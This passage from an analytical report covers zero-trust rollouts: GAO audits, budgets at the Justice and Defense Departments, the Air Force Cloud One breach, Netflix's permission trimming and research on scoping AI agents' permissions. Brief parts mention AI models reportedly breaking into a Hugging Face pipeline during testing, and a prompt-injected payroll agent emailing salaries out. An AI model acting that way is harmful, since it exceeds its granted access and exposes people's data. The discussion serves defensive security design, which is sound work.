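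The Department of Health and Human Services had no central zero-trust plan. Its officials told GAO that they were instead tracking progress across the department's many component agencies. GAO recommended that the department write a plan and made five more recommendations about what the plan should contain. These findings provide little evidence about whether any particular part of the department checks requests properly.

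The officials' percentages and GAO's count can both be right, since the percentages measured progress toward OMB's goals and GAO counted the agencies that had written down everything the guidance called for. Neither figure measures how much access the agencies removed. GAO has also pointed out that there is no widely accepted definition of a fully functional zero-trust architecture, so 87% can't mean that the agencies were 87% of the way to having one.

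OMB wanted agencies to document zero-trust progress on all their high-value assets and high-impact systems, where a breach would do the most harm. Bracken reports that 13 of the 22 agencies had fully done this, six had done it in part and three hadn't done it at all. GAO was concerned that an agency's leaders can't plan for the money they need if they don't know the state of these systems. The gap also weakens the earlier percentages. If nine agencies hadn't fully documented progress on their most important systems in 2026, it is hard to see how a progress figure from 2024 could have reflected the condition of those systems.

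GAO told the Department of Homeland Security, among other agencies, to finish this documentation. The department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) produced the grading scale that agencies were supposed to use.

Officials gave GAO many reasons for the gaps, including shortages of staff and money. Thirteen of the 17 agencies accepted the recommendations and four took no position.

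### Who is on the system

The plans of at least four departments didn't fully identify the actors in their systems. GAO recommended that Agriculture, Education, Energy, and Health and Human Services do so, and these are four of the first six agencies in its alphabetical list. An actor here is roughly the same as a principal, meaning a person or an account that a program uses.

Rose and colleagues put this step first in their NIST guide to migration, before listing devices and writing rules. OMB likewise called a complete understanding of an organization's devices, users and systems "a necessary foundation".

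Suppose a benefits agency has a program that sends out payment files every night, using an account a contractor created in 2011. The contractor has left, and the account isn't on anyone's list. The agency now puts a gateway in front of the payments database. That night the program requests access, and the policy engine has no record of it. If the engine denies the request, the payments stop. If a technician hurriedly adds a rule that admits anything from that server, the payments go out, but the agency is again trusting a request because of where it comes from. To write a narrower rule, someone has to know what the account is for.

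Other steps depend on the same knowledge. Staff need to know what an account normally does to tell whether its activity is unusual, and who owns it to close it when that person leaves. OMB noted that large agencies with many separate logins had to consolidate them to be able to disable departing employees' accounts promptly.

People are easier to list than programs because the personnel office already tracks them, and OMB expected identity systems to draw on personnel records. Usually nobody keeps an equivalent register of programs. AI agents will make the list longer, but an agent that runs under an employee's account won't appear on it. A company that doesn't know what its existing program accounts are for will have trouble working out which ones its agents have started to use.

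### A close-up of the Secret Service

A smaller audit shows the difference between fixing a plan and fixing a system more clearly. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022) examined the Secret Service, which had set four milestones: assess its systems against federal guidance, adopt cloud services, improve its event logging, and move to IPv6, a newer version of the internet's addressing system. By November 2022 the agency had finished the assessment and made progress on cloud services and logging. It had a plan for IPv6 but hadn't met OMB's long-standing requirements for public-facing systems. Because GAO looked at configuration settings as well as documents, this audit examined the working systems more directly than the 2026 audit did.

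The Secret Service wrote its plan before OMB issued M-22-09, and the plan's milestones didn't cover everything the memo required. Some of the missing work was already under way, but nobody had added it to the plan, so managers couldn't see all of the agency's work in one place.

GAO recommended that the Secret Service update the plan and meet the IPv6 requirements, particularly for its public-facing systems. By January 2023, about two months later, GAO had confirmed that the agency had updated the plan. The IPv6 recommendation was still open in January 2026 because the agency hadn't provided enough evidence to close it.

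The agency may have done more on IPv6 than it documented, and IPv6 doesn't itself control who gets access to what. GAO cared about it because it makes additional security features available. But if the Secret Service is typical, agencies could address many of the 40 new recommendations within months by rewriting documents, without changing what an intruder can reach.

### The Justice Department's request

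The Justice Department isn't among the five agencies that passed the 2026 audit. In its *Justice Information Sharing Technology FY 2027 Performance Budget Congressional Submission*, the department asks for $149 million for its separate shared technology account, up from $38.5 million in 2026. Almost all of the increase, $110.3 million, is for zero trust and closely related security work.

The department wants $44.3 million of the increase for its unclassified systems, to pay for central sign-in, monitoring of its cloud services and more capacity for logs. The other $66.1 million is for national security systems outside the FBI, including classified ones.

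The department has about 160,000 users and more than 275,000 endpoints (workstations, laptops, servers and mobile devices). The $110.3 million is therefore roughly $690 per user or $400 per endpoint. Without the national security part, it is about $277 per user or $161 per endpoint.

The $277 figure is the better guide for an ordinary company, since few companies run classified networks. The $690 figure isn't a true price per user, because presumably only a fraction of the 160,000 people use the national security systems. The cost would be far higher for each of those people and lower for everyone else.

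About 90% of the increase, $99.5 million, is for software. The remaining $10.8 million is for contract labor, and the department asks for no new positions. So the money would go mostly to identity, enforcement and monitoring tools, with little left for finding out what each program does, writing rules for it and closing exceptions. Existing staff would have to do most of that work, much as application owners did at Google, and the request doesn't include their time.

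### Why one year's increase is not the total cost

The $110.3 million comes on top of what the department already spends. For the unclassified systems, the existing base is $31.9 million, including the salaries of 25 people. Adding the $44.3 million brings the 2027 total to $76.2 million, or $476 per user. That figure is a better measure of the yearly cost of running such controls than $277 per user, which counts only the added money.

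The request also covers only one year of a program that continues. The department's projections for the following two years show how different the two parts are:

| Increase over the existing base | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclassified systems | $44.3 million | about $47 million | about $50 million |
| National security systems outside the FBI | $66.1 million | $14.9 million | $15.6 million |
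| Both | $110.3 million | about $62 million | about $66 million |
| Both, per user | $690 | about $390 | about $410 |

(The 2028 and 2029 figures for unclassified systems are approximate because the department's own tables differ slightly.)

Most of the national security money appears to be a one-time software purchase, since the software line falls by $51.3 million in 2028. Spending on the unclassified systems rises each year. A company that multiplied $690 by the number of years it expected to run its controls would therefore overestimate the national security part. If it treated $277 as a single payment, it would miss most of the cost of the unclassified systems. The increase totals about $240 million over the three years, or roughly $1,500 per user.

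The request also leaves out earlier spending. Before the request, the department had installed detection software on its 275,000 endpoints and begun moving applications to the central sign-in system. An earlier Department of Justice budget document shows the account also receiving about $21 million a year in reimbursements, some from the FBI.

Some of the request would buy things a company might want even if it didn't limit what each laptop can reach, such as software that looks for intruders on laptops. Including them makes the per-user figure too high as a price for access limits alone, but leaving out staff time and earlier spending makes it too low. The figure is still useful as a rough check on a private company's estimate, which should fall in the same range or have a good reason not to.

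### What the department says it would have to undo

Congress cut the account by $108 million in fiscal 2024, so the increase now requested is only slightly larger than that cut. Funding has stayed low since. FedScoop's *Justice wants $110.3M to boost zero-trust cybersecurity in fiscal 2027* reports that the department requested a much smaller increase of $11.8 million for fiscal 2026 and didn't get it.

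The department says the cut has already forced it to spend less on labor for the move to a single sign-in system. Without the new money, it would also have to give up the system's licenses and return applications to their previous state. An intruder who got into one application could then move through the department's systems more easily, which is what the SolarWinds cleanup was supposed to prevent.

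It would also abandon its network broker, a cloud service that connects an authenticated user and device only to specific applications, and return to ordinary VPNs. It would have to switch off the detection software on its computers and phones as well.

Budget requests are written to persuade, so the Justice Department has reason to make the consequences of a refusal sound grim. Its controls have stayed in place for two years with funding at $38.5 million, although it says this is less than its users and endpoints require. If it were refused again, it might find the money elsewhere before switching off protection on 275,000 devices.

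Even so, much of what enforces the limits is rented software, so they last only as long as somebody pays for it. Removing the limits also takes work, because staff have to move each application back and find out what has changed in the meantime. A company that subscribes to a gateway for its AI agents takes on the same kind of commitment. If it later cancels, it has to either stop the agents or let them run with broad access.

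### What Congress has done so far

As of early December 2026, Congress hasn't approved the request. The House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies* (2026) records a vote of 32 to 28 on May 13 for the bill that covers the department. As introduced, the bill gives the technology account $50 million. That is $11.5 million more than in 2026, or about a tenth of the increase the department wanted. The bill also lets the attorney general move up to $40 million into the account from the department's other technology funds. Even with the full transfer, the account would have $90 million, and the department would have $40 million less for its other technology.

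Congress has not finished the annual spending bills, and fiscal 2027 began on October 1 under a temporary measure. The House gave the measure, which provides funding through December 11, final approval on September 1 (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). Such measures generally keep agencies at existing funding levels, which for this account would mean about $38.5 million a year.

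Lawmakers now expect another extension. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) quotes Senator Mike Rounds, a member of the Senate's spending committee, as expecting one that lasts until February or March. The administration has reportedly suggested March 31. Half the fiscal year would be over by then, and the department would still be running its controls on the old budget unless the extension made an exception for it.

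## The US Defense Department's 2027 deadline

The Defense Department set a deadline of September 30, 2027, three years after the civilian agencies' deadline. It also defined its goal more precisely by publishing a list of 91 activities that its components must complete by then. Officials could therefore measure progress by counting completed activities, and in February 2025, 14% were complete.

According to the DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD’s Compliance with the FY 2022 National Defense Authorization* (2025), Congress passed a law in December 2021 that required the department to write a zero-trust strategy and each component (a military service, agency, command or similar unit) to submit a plan within a year of the strategy. The department set up a central zero-trust office in January 2022 and issued the strategy that October. The strategy lists 152 activities. The 91 due in 2027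 make up the "target level", and the other 61 are more advanced and aren't due until fiscal 2032.

(The Trump administration calls the department the Department of War, or DoW, and some of the recent documents use that name.)

### Three of the 91 activities

The list comes from the office of the department's chief information officer (DoD CIO). One activity on it, Inventory User, requires a component to identify its ordinary users and those with administrator rights. The component must also find every application that manages its own accounts, such as a spare-parts application at an air base that has its own user names and passwords. Staff can do this by hand at first. They also have to decide which source of identities is authoritative, so that they know which record to trust if the personnel system shows that a sergeant has left but the spare-parts application still has the sergeant's account.

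Deny User by Default Policy goes further by requiring the component to review permissions, revoke the ones that people and programs don't need, and change its applications to refuse anyone without the right role. On the air base, someone would have to decide who needs to edit the spare-parts records, and everyone else would lose that ability.

In the activity called Define Data Tagging Standards, the department and its components agree on a standard set of labels for files. The labels can show, for example, that a file concerns aircraft maintenance and that allied forces may read it. Components then start using the labels, and later activities introduce tools to apply them.

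Many activities allow exceptions. Users who don't fit the standard process for opening and closing accounts, for instance, can stay outside it if the component accepts the risk and reviews their cases regularly. The list also includes a form of audit mode for the tools that stop sensitive data from leaving the network.

### From "on track" to 14%

In April 2024, senior officials said the department was on track to meet the deadline, as Joint Base San Antonio reported. A month later, a senior official told DefenseScoop (2024) that there was pressure to go significantly faster.

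The 14% figure came ten months after the first of these statements. *'Zero Trust' architecture could prevent adversary data theft, protect warfighters* (Lopez, 2025) attributes it to the central office, which based it on the components' submitted plans. The figure covers all 58 components, although the Inspector General counted only 45 required plans, probably because some plans cover several components. Colonel Gary Kipe, the office's chief of staff, said the department was doing well but was "not anywhere close to being done."

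By then 28 months had passed since the strategy came out, so components had been completing about half a percent of the work per month. To finish in the remaining 31 months, they would have to complete nearly 3% per month, more than five times as much. This doesn't quite prove the officials of 2024 wrong, since a department can be on track if its schedule puts most of the work at the end. But delays are hard to detect until late in such a schedule.

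The 14% could understate progress because it counts only finished activities. A component that has moved 90% of its users to a new sign-in system gets no credit until it moves the rest. At Google, a count of computers moved would have stayed close to zero during the years of groundwork. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon 14% of the way to zero trust compliance* (2025) reports that Kipe also said the finished activities could stop an intruder from moving through the network, which would make them more important than a simple count shows.

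A shared product could also complete many activities at once. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs networks and other services for much of the department, offers a package called Thunderdome that combines dozens of commercial products. As of January 2025, Thunderdome covered 85 of the 91 activities. DISA's deputy director, Christopher Barnhurst, calls the product "real two years ahead" of the deadline in GovCIO Media's *Inside the Pentagon’s 2025 Cyber, Tech, Acquisition Reforms*. A component that buys Thunderdome still has to connect its applications to it and decide who may use them.

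The percentage may also overstate progress. Every activity counts the same, so compiling a list of users by hand adds as much as removing those users' excess permissions, and components have an incentive to do the easy activities first. It was also unclear at first what finishing an activity meant. When the DoD CIO revised the list, it added a description of the end state for each target-level activity because people had asked what the activities were supposed to accomplish. It also had to clarify which activities were the components' responsibility and which were the central department's. Two components that both reported an activity as complete may have done quite different things.

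The Navy's Flank Speed platform, which staff use for communication and collaboration, has met all the target-level zero-trust activities and 60 of the 61 advanced ones, according to a newsletter from the DoD CIO. This shows that the activities are achievable, at least on a modern cloud platform under one management. The Navy still has to extend the results to its other systems.

By September 2025 the central office had been telling components it was "time to buy", according to its head, Randy Resnick, in Defense One's *Pentagon preps for end-of-year, zero trust blitz* (2025). He said they would need all of the 24 months they had left. Once suppliers delivered the equipment, components had to install it, write policies and move their users and data. If many components were only starting to buy three years after the strategy, they still had most of the enforcement work to do.

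GAO's *IT Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) gives some idea of how such projects usually go. It surveyed 24 of the department's major business programs, which cover functions such as health care and financial management. Twenty said they were implementing zero trust, and four had no plan to do so by the deadline. Seven of the 24 had fallen behind their overall schedules since January 2023, by a median of 15 months, and the zero-trust deadline is now less than ten months away.

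### Planning without an equipment list

The Inspector General examined 11 of the 45 component plans and found that seven contained everything the law required. GAO found a lower rate among civilian agencies, five in 22, but it applied different tests. Both audits looked only at plans. The Inspector General chose the 11 plans to represent a range of components rather than at random, so the result doesn't show how many of the other 34 are complete.

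The Defense Media Activity, one of the four that failed, produces the military's news and broadcasts. It couldn't say what it needed to buy because it didn't know what equipment it had. It was working with DISA to find out and had no estimate of when they would finish. Later, in the third year of the program, it told the auditors that it had identified its networks and systems but was still listing the hardware and software in each.

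The other three had been relying on other organizations. The Defense Finance and Accounting Service, which handles military pay, was waiting for DISA to decide what Thunderdome would offer. The Defense Legal Services Agency was also waiting for information from DISA and did not submit a plan until December 2024, more than a year late. The National Guard Bureau had assumed that the Army and the Air Force would include its systems in their plans because the systems ran on their networks. The plan it eventually sent was 107 days late and contained none of the required elements.

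The central office told the finance service that it still had to plan, even if it used another agency's product. A company could easily repeat this mistake with AI agents. Its payroll department may assume that the team running the agent platform has limited what the payroll agent can do, while that team assumes that payroll has decided which records the agent needs. The agent would then keep the access it started with.

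### Weapons and building controls

Meeting the September 2027 target in full would still leave out much of the military, because the target covers only information technology on unclassified and secret networks. When the auditors finished, the department had not completed zero-trust policies for weapon systems or operational technology. Operational technology is the hardware and software that run physical equipment, such as the ventilation that keeps operating rooms sterile in military hospitals.

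The central office went slowly because zero trust calls for repeated checks, and in a weapon, a check at the wrong moment could delay the release of a munition and cause a mission to fail. The Inspector General accepted that these systems were difficult but still wanted dates. The department promised policies for operational technology by December 2025 and for infrastructure and weapons by December 2026.

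The department has since published a list of activities for operational technology, 84 of them at the target level. Slides from the DoW CIO (2025) give fiscal 2030 as a "notional" date for reaching that level. A revised strategy was meant to bring weapons and operational technology into the program. In September 2025 Resnick expected its release by January, and according to SC Media's *Updated Pentagon zero trust strategy release imminent*, he later expected it around March 2026.

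### Why identity and labels hold up the rest

Kipe named two gaps that could keep the department from finishing, no matter what else it did. It lacked a shared way to manage identities across its components and a standard for labeling data.

Suppose a Navy mechanic requests an Air Force spare-parts record. The gateway has to recognize an identity issued by the Navy and look up the mechanic's job. If the Navy and the Air Force describe jobs differently, the gateway can't apply one rule to both. It also needs labels that describe what the record contains. Without them, the Air Force can let allied mechanics into the whole application or keep them out, but it can't easily let them read the maintenance instructions while hiding the stock levels. Tools that encrypt documents or stop them from leaving the network use the same labels to determine what to protect. A component can install all of these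 tools without labels, but they will enforce only crude rules.

In February 2025, Kipe expected to have both pieces by the end of that September. Yet in November 2026 DISA was still looking for a company to build a prototype of a new identity system for the whole department. *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security* (Mitchell, 2026) describes the solicitation. According to DISA, the department's existing shared identity system has fragmented directories and a very slow link between the services' own systems. It also can't consider changing facts about a user when deciding on access, and some of its workflows break financial rules that require certain roles to be kept separate.

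DISA has until September 2027 to provide the shared identity service, the same month the components are supposed to finish. A component that waits for the new system will have hardly any time to connect its applications, but one that connects them to the old system may have to do much of the work twice.

Some of the identity work has moved ahead. In February 2026 the department announced an automated process to replace the paper form staff had used for decades to request access, according to the DoW CIO's *Automated Workflow for System Access* (2026). Providing access is harder for people without the military's standard smart card. MeriTalk reports that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency has about 1.4 million separate logons, and that its users include retirees, family members and new recruits to government who need access to complete their security clearances. The department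 recently assigned another agency to provide access without the card.

AI agents would also need both pieces. The DoD CIO's list already requires components to use the central identity system to register devices and the accounts that programs use, except those they exempt or mark for retirement. Labels may be the bigger problem for a company. The payroll agent needed an email about a four-day week, and its owner might be willing to let it read messages about working hours but not about an illness. The gateway can enforce that rule only if labels distinguish the two kinds of message, and few companies have labeled their email that way.

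### Running it afterwards

DISA's director, Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, is worried about who will operate the system. *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era* (Harper, 2026) quotes him at a conference in November calling the work of configuring gateways, firewalls and network segments "non-trivial". He said that handing such an environment to a military command and expecting it to get the right data to the right place is "a dream" unless somebody trains the people who run it. DISA is developing the training at the same time as the system.

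Stanton also wants AI agents to handle some of the defense, because human operators can't keep up with attackers who use AI. He warned that automatic changes to the current network could have unforeseen effects, so the department has to simplify and standardize it first.

He had also been thinking about an incident in which OpenAI models reportedly broke into a data pipeline at the AI company Hugging Face during internal testing. He said the Pentagon didn't need separate defenses against models that go astray, because the same defenses apply whether or not an intrusion is intentional. That seems right for a model trying to get in from outside, but it is less convincing for an agent that the department has given valid credentials.

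### The money

In its fiscal 2025 budget request, the department asked for about $977 million for zero trust and nearly $300 million for managing identities and credentials. These one-year requests don't show what Congress provided or what the department spent. They also don't show the cost of the 91 activities, which span five years and include work that components do with existing staff.

The department has roughly three million service members and civilian employees, counting reserves. The zero-trust request comes to about $325 per person, or about $425 with identity included, if the two sums don't overlap. The Justice Department's planned 2027 total for its unclassified systems was $476 per user. The figures are close partly by luck, because many reservists seldom log in and the military figure leaves out contractors who do. Still, two very different departments asked for a few hundred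 dollars per person per year, so that range is a more credible starting point than either request alone.

### The Cloud One breach

On November 27, 2026, Reuters reported that hackers had broken into Cloud One, the Air Force's main cloud platform (*Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform*, The Straits Times, 2026). Scores of applications run on it, including some for pay and logistics and one that tracks bombs and missiles at more than 200 locations. Reuters couldn't establish who the hackers were, how far they got or whether they took any data.

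Too little is known about the cause of the breach to judge the zero-trust program by it. One unnamed source said that the intruders used a software flaw to reach the control plane, the part of a cloud platform that manages everything else on it. Reuters couldn't identify the flaw. If a fix had been available for months, the Air Force had neglected something that the 91 activities cover. But if nobody had known about the flaw, even a platform that had completed all 91 might have been vulnerable, and anyone who controls the control plane may be able to change the access rules. Judging the program would also require knowing which activities Cloud One had completed. *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks* (Bernstein, 2026) reports experts as saying that zero trust is a moving target and not an end state, which is true whatever caused the breach.

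According to Reuters' sources, the Air Force's effort to move back-office applications to Cloud One then came to a halt, and some users lost their administrator rights. Staff also couldn't update applications already on the platform, just as a new batch of serious software flaws became public across the industry. Emergency restrictions can block necessary work too, and there is no time to run them in audit mode first.

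## Netflix: removing unused permissions from software

The federal agencies tried to write down what access each person and program needed before limiting it. Netflix let new software start with more permissions than it needed, recorded which ones it used, and automatically removed the rest. Because Netflix did this to programs rather than employees, its experience is more relevant to AI agents than the migrations at Google or in the government.

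Netflix runs its applications on Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud platform where each application acts under a machine identity called a role. A role's permissions can be as narrow as reading and writing in one folder. But AWS has thousands of permissions, and in *Interview with Travis McPeak* (Farrow, 2018), McPeak, a security engineer at Netflix, says that even experts may struggle to work out which ones an application needs.

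Developers can save time by using a wildcard, a symbol that grants every action in a service or even in the whole account. In the abstract of a January 2018 talk, McPeak explains that developers want to ship features, so they choose whatever lets them work fast. Security staff couldn't review every application by hand, so they tended to review the important ones and ignore the others.

### From a standard set to a trimmed one

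When a developer at Netflix created an application, the deployment tool gave the application its own role with a standard set of mostly harmless permissions. Most applications never needed a review, but if one had to do something unusual or dangerous, the developers and the security team reviewed it together.

A program called Aardvark collected AWS's data on what each role had used. Another, Netflix's *Repokid*, then replaced the role's policy with a new one that removed access to services the role had not used. McPeak says only that this happened after "a threshold of time", but Policy Sentry's *Comparison to related tools* gives the threshold as 30 days. If an application broke, staff could restore its earlier permissions with the push of a button.

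Developers who wanted a permission back needed only a quick conversation with the security team. Netflix could grant these requests generously because Repokid would remove the permission again if nobody used it.

An application that people had stopped using eventually lost all its permissions. Abandoned software is dangerous because it keeps its original access while nobody patches it. The method also helps with active accounts that nobody remembers, like the departed contractor's account that sends a benefits agency's payments. The log records what the account does each night, even if no one can say why it exists.

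AWS's usage data originally covered whole services, so an application that only read files from storage would also have kept permission to delete them. McPeak was therefore too generous in calling the results "perfect least-privilege policies" on the grounds that everything that remained was in use. According to ramimac.me's *Steampipe + Access Advisor*, AWS began adding data on individual actions in June 2020, starting with file storage.

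### The January job

Suppose a company manages its payslip application this way, with a waiting period of 90 days. The application goes live in March with access to a database, file storage, a logging service, a message queue and a long-term archive. Each month it reads the database, stores the payslips and writes to the log. By mid-June it has not used the queue or the archive, so the tool removes both permissions. The queue permission was part of the standard set, and removing it causes no problems.

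But the application needs the archive in January, when it files the year's tax statements there, much as the employee in Google's example needed an accounting tool only in December. The January run now gets an access error. If monitoring catches the error, an engineer restores the old permissions and the statements are a little late. If the application ignores the error, the company may not find out until an employee asks for a missing statement. The archive then goes unused for another 90 days, so the tool removes the permission again in the spring and the next January run fails too.

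A 13-month waiting period would prevent this, but it would also leave every unneeded permission in place for 13 months. Netflix instead excluded applications with rare needs from the automatic process and reviewed them by hand. McPeak says there were relatively few of these. But somebody has to know about the January job to exclude it, and the method was supposed to make that kind of knowledge unnecessary.

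Usage data can also miss actions that happen every day. Security Boulevard's *Least privilege automated and gift wrapped for you* (2021) notes that AWS's activity log still left out many actions, so a policy built from it could lack a vital permission.

### Who pays when something breaks

Suppose the company has 1,000 applications, and a careful review of each takes four hours. Reviewing them all would take 4,000 hours, or a little over two engineer-years, and the reviews would go out of date as the applications changed. If automatic trimming broke 20 applications, and each failure took six hours to diagnose and repair, the repairs would take 120 hours, plus the work of building and running the tool. These numbers are invented, and McPeak doesn't say how often Repokid broke something. But at six hours per failure, trimming would have to break about two-thirds of the applications before the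 repairs took as long as the reviews.

The security team saves most of the 4,000 hours, while the 120 hours fall largely on the developers who are on call when something fails, and they can't choose when that happens. The hours also don't include what late tax statements cost the company. In *Minimizing Privilege Assignment Errors in Cloud Services*, Sanders and Yue (2018) weigh the risk of excess permissions against the effort of correcting missing ones. Writing a policy by hand requires someone to judge in advance which permissions are needed. Trimming permissions by use postpones that work until a mistake shows up, which works well as long as mistakes are easy to notice and quick to reverse.

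Netflix put much of its effort into detecting broken applications quickly, telling developers about coming changes, and letting them postpone or block a change. A company that copied only the removal step would avoid this work but break more applications. When several free tools were available, Security Boulevard still wrote of the "high bar" of putting least privilege into operation.

Others have applied the same idea to staff permissions. *Reducing AWS Permission Explosion* (Moolrajani, 2023) describes a tool that rewrites roles every week based on 90 days of use. Splitting a broad administrator role into smaller ones cut the number of permissions per user from 75 to 32.

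Netflix put Repokid's code on GitHub in May 2017, and it was last changed there in July 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. A few months later, AWS began selling its own reports of unused access at $0.20 for each role or user analyzed. Netflix may have switched to those reports or continued developing Repokid in private.

### How much access programs leave unused

The best-known figure comes from Microsoft's *State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*, which found in 2023 that people and programs used 1% of the permissions they had. The data came from more than 500 risk assessments across Microsoft's, Amazon's and Google's clouds, according to Redmond Magazine's *Microsoft Suggests Tracking Cloud Permissions in 2023 Report* (2023). Organizations that undergo such an assessment may not be typical. Microsoft also had a product to sell, and it announced the figure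 in a post about improvements to its identity software (Microsoft, 2023).

Two years earlier, Microsoft's *2021 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2021) had found that more than 90% of identities used less than 5% of their permissions. Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Risk Report* (2024) found that identities used 2% of their permissions. It covered 209 million identities that Microsoft's own permissions product found among its customers. The samples differ, so the change from 1% to 2% doesn't show that anyone had become more careful.

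Inactive accounts partly explain why so few permissions are used, because they use none of their permissions, however narrow those are. CPS-VO's *Just 1% of Cloud Permissions Are Actively Used*, a summary of the 2023 findings, reports that over 60% of identities were inactive and that programs and other machine identities outnumbered people ten to one.

*Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, July 2026), a university study, gives a more independent measurement. It examined 789 open-source applications made up of small functions that AWS runs on demand. The researchers worked out from the code which permissions each application needed and compared them with those its developers had granted. The median was nine permissions granted and one needed, and 47.7% of the applications had more than they needed.

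Together, the applications had 538,390 permissions and needed 1,896, or about 0.4%, compared with Microsoft's 1%. The total mostly reflects how many developers used wildcards, because one wildcard can add thousands of permissions. The 184 applications that used them held about 98% of all the permissions. The median is a better guide to an ordinary program, and by that measure most of the access is still surplus.

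Yeboah-Duako and Datta also found that 88.6% of the applications gave all their functions the same permissions. In a task-list application, for example, five functions shared six permissions although each needed only one, so the function that displayed the list could also delete everything on it.

Excess permissions are also common on GitHub, where a study cited in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) found them in 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows. The figure doesn't measure how much excess access each workflow had.

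Removing unused permissions seems to break little. Yeboah-Duako and Datta trimmed the permissions of several applications and ran 31 functions in an emulator of AWS. Of these, 24 worked with the original permissions and 23 with the trimmed ones. The one additional failure occurred because the analysis had missed a call that went through another company's software. The test on AWS itself was less complete because one application wouldn't deploy there.

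Reading a program's code can reveal jobs that don't run during monitoring. The payslip application's code refers to the archive from the first day, so an analysis of the code in March would find the January job. McPeak mentioned inspecting the software as a possible addition to Repokid.

### How well past use predicts future use

In *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies* (2024), D'Antoni, Ding and others tested whether a role's activity log can predict which permissions it will need. Most of them worked at AWS, which sells tools for this purpose. They collected three months of logs for 11 real roles that coworkers had volunteered, and wrote software that narrowed each role's policy to fit its log. On average, it removed 76% of the actions a policy had allowed.

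They then built policies from only the first part of each log and checked them against the whole log. With the first 5% of requests, the policies for six of the 11 roles already allowed everything that came later, and with the first half, all 11 did. But some roles began by setting things up and did different work afterward, so a policy built from too short a log could block requests the role needed. With the first 10% of requests, one role's policy would have allowed only 62% of the total.

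The software deliberately allowed somewhat more access than the logs showed programs using. If a log showed a program opening several files in one folder, the new policy could allow the whole folder, because a policy that listed only those files would have blocked the next new one. But three months of data can't show whether a policy would block a job that runs once a year.

People are harder to predict than programs. In *Mining Least Privilege Attribute Based Access Control Policies*, Sanders and Yue (2019) studied 16 months of activity by 38 people at a software company. They left out the company's programs because those behaved so consistently that their logs could be turned directly into policies. The people averaged 66 kinds of action in the first month and 168 over the whole period, so a policy based on the first month would have blocked a good deal of their later work.

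### When the program is an agent

An agent with varied tasks will probably look more like the 38 people than like an ordinary program, and reading its code won't reveal what access it will need.

Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub. A common type of access token lets it use about 40 tools in every repository its user can reach, and 16 of those tools can make changes. It needs two read-only tools to summarize the open issues in one repository. The next task may be to fix a program that won't build, which requires writing code, and the one after that may involve another repository.

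After three months of such work, the log would record the assistant reading and writing in many repositories, and a tool like Repokid would leave all of that access in place. The assistant could then change code in a dozen repositories while summarizing the issues in one. It would also lack access to a thirteenth repository when somebody asked about it. A longer waiting period would reduce the refusals but let more access pile up.

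Netflix had another protection for applications that needed broad permissions. In *Netflix's layered approach to reducing risk of credential compromise*, McPeak recommends dividing the cloud into separate accounts, so that an attacker who takes over one can't damage the others. A company could likewise put an agent in its own account if the agent's work is too varied to trim its permissions.

Attackers can also distort an agent's log. D'Antoni and colleagues assume that nobody makes malicious requests during the period they learn from. If an attacker uses a comment in a timesheet to trick the payroll agent into emailing salaries to an outsider, the log records that the agent used outside email, and the tool keeps that permission.

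Breakage may also be harder to notice with an agent. The payslip program stops with an error when it can't reach the archive, but a payroll agent that can't open the clerk's mailbox may finish anyway and report a mismatch that one email would have explained. Nothing appears to be broken, so nobody restores the permission.

### Permissions for one task at a time

One alternative is to give an agent new permissions for each task and withdraw them afterward. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to do this instead of attaching permissions to a lasting agent identity. The assistant would get two reading tools for the summary and permission to write only when it had something to repair. It would no longer keep permissions from past tasks.

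But a person or program has to work out which permissions each task needs before it starts. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, trained a small language model to read a task description and predict which of 15 permissions the task required. The dataset had 600 tasks from an invented company with six departments, and Noyan set aside 100 of them for testing.

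Noyan started from an agent with all 15 permissions and weighted each permission by how dangerous it was. Limiting agents to what their department was allowed removed 27.9% of the exposure. Adding the prediction for each task raised that to 84.4%. The measure counts every permission removed, including those the task needed, so a system that denied every permission would score 100%.

The small model withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of the tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, did so in 11%, but it also granted more unnecessary permissions. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should withhold necessary permissions in fewer than 10% of tasks while keeping its grants precise, and no version met both criteria. No agent carried out the tasks, so the 21% isn't a failure rate. An agent that found a permission missing could have asked for it.

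Current models would presumably make better predictions, but Noyan argues that much of the remaining error came from permissions that were too coarse. A single permission to read the database, which covered both harmless and sensitive records, accounted for about a third of the remaining risk. Netflix had the same problem with usage data that covered whole services.

A better model also can't predict what the agent will discover during the task. "Check the March payroll" doesn't mention a mailbox, and the agent learns it needs one only when an employee's hours don't match. It then has to ask for more access mid-task. If the clerk approves such requests, the company has replaced an occasional failure in January with small interruptions all year. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends judging these systems by wrong refusals, delay and the burden on users, as well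 as by the attacks they stop. It also warns that a manipulated prompt may ask for broader permissions than the task requires.

Parkinson and colleagues propose a compromise, which they haven't yet tested. An agent would start with a small permanent set of permissions and borrow others for a limited time, within bounds set by its owner. Borrowing would use up a budget, and the agent would see how much each option would use before choosing. If it kept borrowing the same permission for legitimate work, the owner could make that permission permanent. Repokid works in the opposite direction, starting with a broad set of permissions and removing those a program doesn't use.

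After an agent loses access to a mailbox, the messages it has read are still in its context. The proposed system would therefore record what kinds of access the agent had held during the session and block some combinations outright. For instance, an agent that had handled both untrusted text and sensitive data could not then send anything outside or change any records. The payroll agent could read the employee's email about the four-day week and compare it with the payroll data, but the clerk would have to make the correction.

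## Anthropic: limiting its own agents

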